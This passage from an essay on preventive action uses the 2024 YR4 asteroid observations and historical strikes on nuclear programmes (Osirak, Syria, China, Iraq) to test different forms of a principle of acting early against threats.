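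Astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope could still detect asteroid 2024 YR4. NASA now expects it to pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface, and stresses that the asteroid's orbit has not changed, only what is known about it. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), the astronomers also ruled out any collision with the Earth in the next hundred years. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) warns that small asteroids like this one are common and soon become too faint for ground-based telescopes, so judging the danger in time can depend on observations from space.

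### Which nuclear programmes get attacked

Three of these cases concern nuclear programmes or the fear of them, and there have been enough others for a statistical study. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Attacks were more likely between countries with a history of violent conflict. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and reproduced this result. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps correctly identified the governments that had "seriously considered" an attack.

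Fuhrmann adds that every country attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic, although several democracies built or considered building them. This pattern could reflect good judgement, since a violent record is evidence of what a government may do, or bias, since people tend to believe the worst of their enemies. The statistics are evidence about why some countries get attacked, but not about whether the attackers were right.

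More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not seem to deter attackers who feel sufficiently threatened. If so, Buchanan and Keohane's penalties might have to be very heavy to deter them. The finding also fits poorly with Reiter's view that governments avoid striking first because it is so damaging politically.

Concern about the reaction has discouraged some governments from attacking. Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials held back from bombing Kahuta partly because they feared condemnation. In 2007 President George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb a reactor in Syria because doing so without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Condemnation may decide a few close cases but have little effect on the general pattern.

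Fuhrmann also points out that neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 was on the verge of building a bomb, and that each depended on one main facility, so Israel had only one target to destroy in each case. Iran had at least six when he wrote. A strike therefore tends to be most feasible when the threat is least imminent and the evidence for it is weakest.

### The limits of testing on history

A successful intervention leaves no catastrophe to observe, so the fact that no Iraqi nuclear bomb exploded cannot show whether the Osirak raid worked. Israel later bombed the Syrian reactor, and Syria then bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

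The choice of cases also affects the result. If Syria had been one of the five instead of Iraq, preventive strikes would look better, because the raid there destroyed a secret reactor and few leaders condemned it. North Korea would also strengthen the case for force, because the United States considered bombing its nuclear plants in 1994 but made a deal instead, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. A critic could reply that North Korea has never used one in war, and that a war in 1994 might have killed a great many people.

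The five cases are also not independent. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the 1981 raid helped create the secret programme that inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War, and memories of that programme made the 2003 claims easier to believe.

It is harder than it seems to judge past cases without hindsight. Robert Johnson's case against attacking China looks wise because China turned out to be cautious, but Mao Zedong had talked casually about nuclear war, and Kennedy was not foolish to worry. Looking for disagreements that people wrote down at the time partly helps. Johnson made his case before China's nuclear test, and the State Department's analysts recorded their doubts about Iraq's nuclear programme before the invasion. But other crises probably had dissenters who turned out to be wrong and have been forgotten.

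### How the forms of the principle compare

The different forms of the principle would have given roughly these answers:

| Form | China | Osirak | Iraq | Swine flu | 2024 YR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act only when the harm is close in time | No | No | No | Wait for an outbreak | Wait until impact is near |
| The greater the threat, the earlier one may act | Attack | Attack | Attack | Vaccinate | Prepare to deflect |
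| Act only with authority from an accountable institution | Probably no | No | No | Congress paid for it | Follow the agreed thresholds |
| Act only if no other option, including waiting, is likely to do better | No | Unclear | No, continue inspections | Make the vaccine, then reconsider | Observe and plan |

The rule that a greater threat justifies earlier action does worst. It would have supported an attack on China that would probably have failed, and it supported the invasion of Iraq. It also gives no reason to stop and reassess, as officials should have done in October 1976.

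A strict time limit gives defensible answers about all three uses of force, but it fails for the other two cases because making a vaccine takes months and a deflection mission takes years. The requirement of authority also does well on the uses of force, though partly by luck, since a Soviet veto in 1964 would have had little to do with whether attacking China was wise.

The version of the principle that compares intervention with every other option fits the five cases best, particularly if it requires stronger evidence for remedies that could do more harm. A 1% chance was enough to justify pointing more telescopes at an asteroid, and 2% was arguably enough to justify ordering a vaccine, but neither would have justified invading a country. This version also explains why the same government could be right to prepare and wrong to act a few months later.

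The principle's advantage over a flat ban on striking first is less certain. It isn't clear that an attack would have been right in any of the three cases about force, so a government that refused to attack would have done at least as well in China and Iraq, and perhaps at Osirak. Bostrom's version is essentially untested, because none of these dangers threatened human extinction and his conditions would have excluded them all.

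The forms of the principle differ most on the raid on the Osirak reactor. A time limit rules the raid out, while the last-chance measure of imminence may permit it, because bombing the reactor once it was running would have spread radioactive material. Comparing the options gives no firm answer without an estimate of how Iraq would react, and historians with access to Iraqi sources still cannot say what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone.
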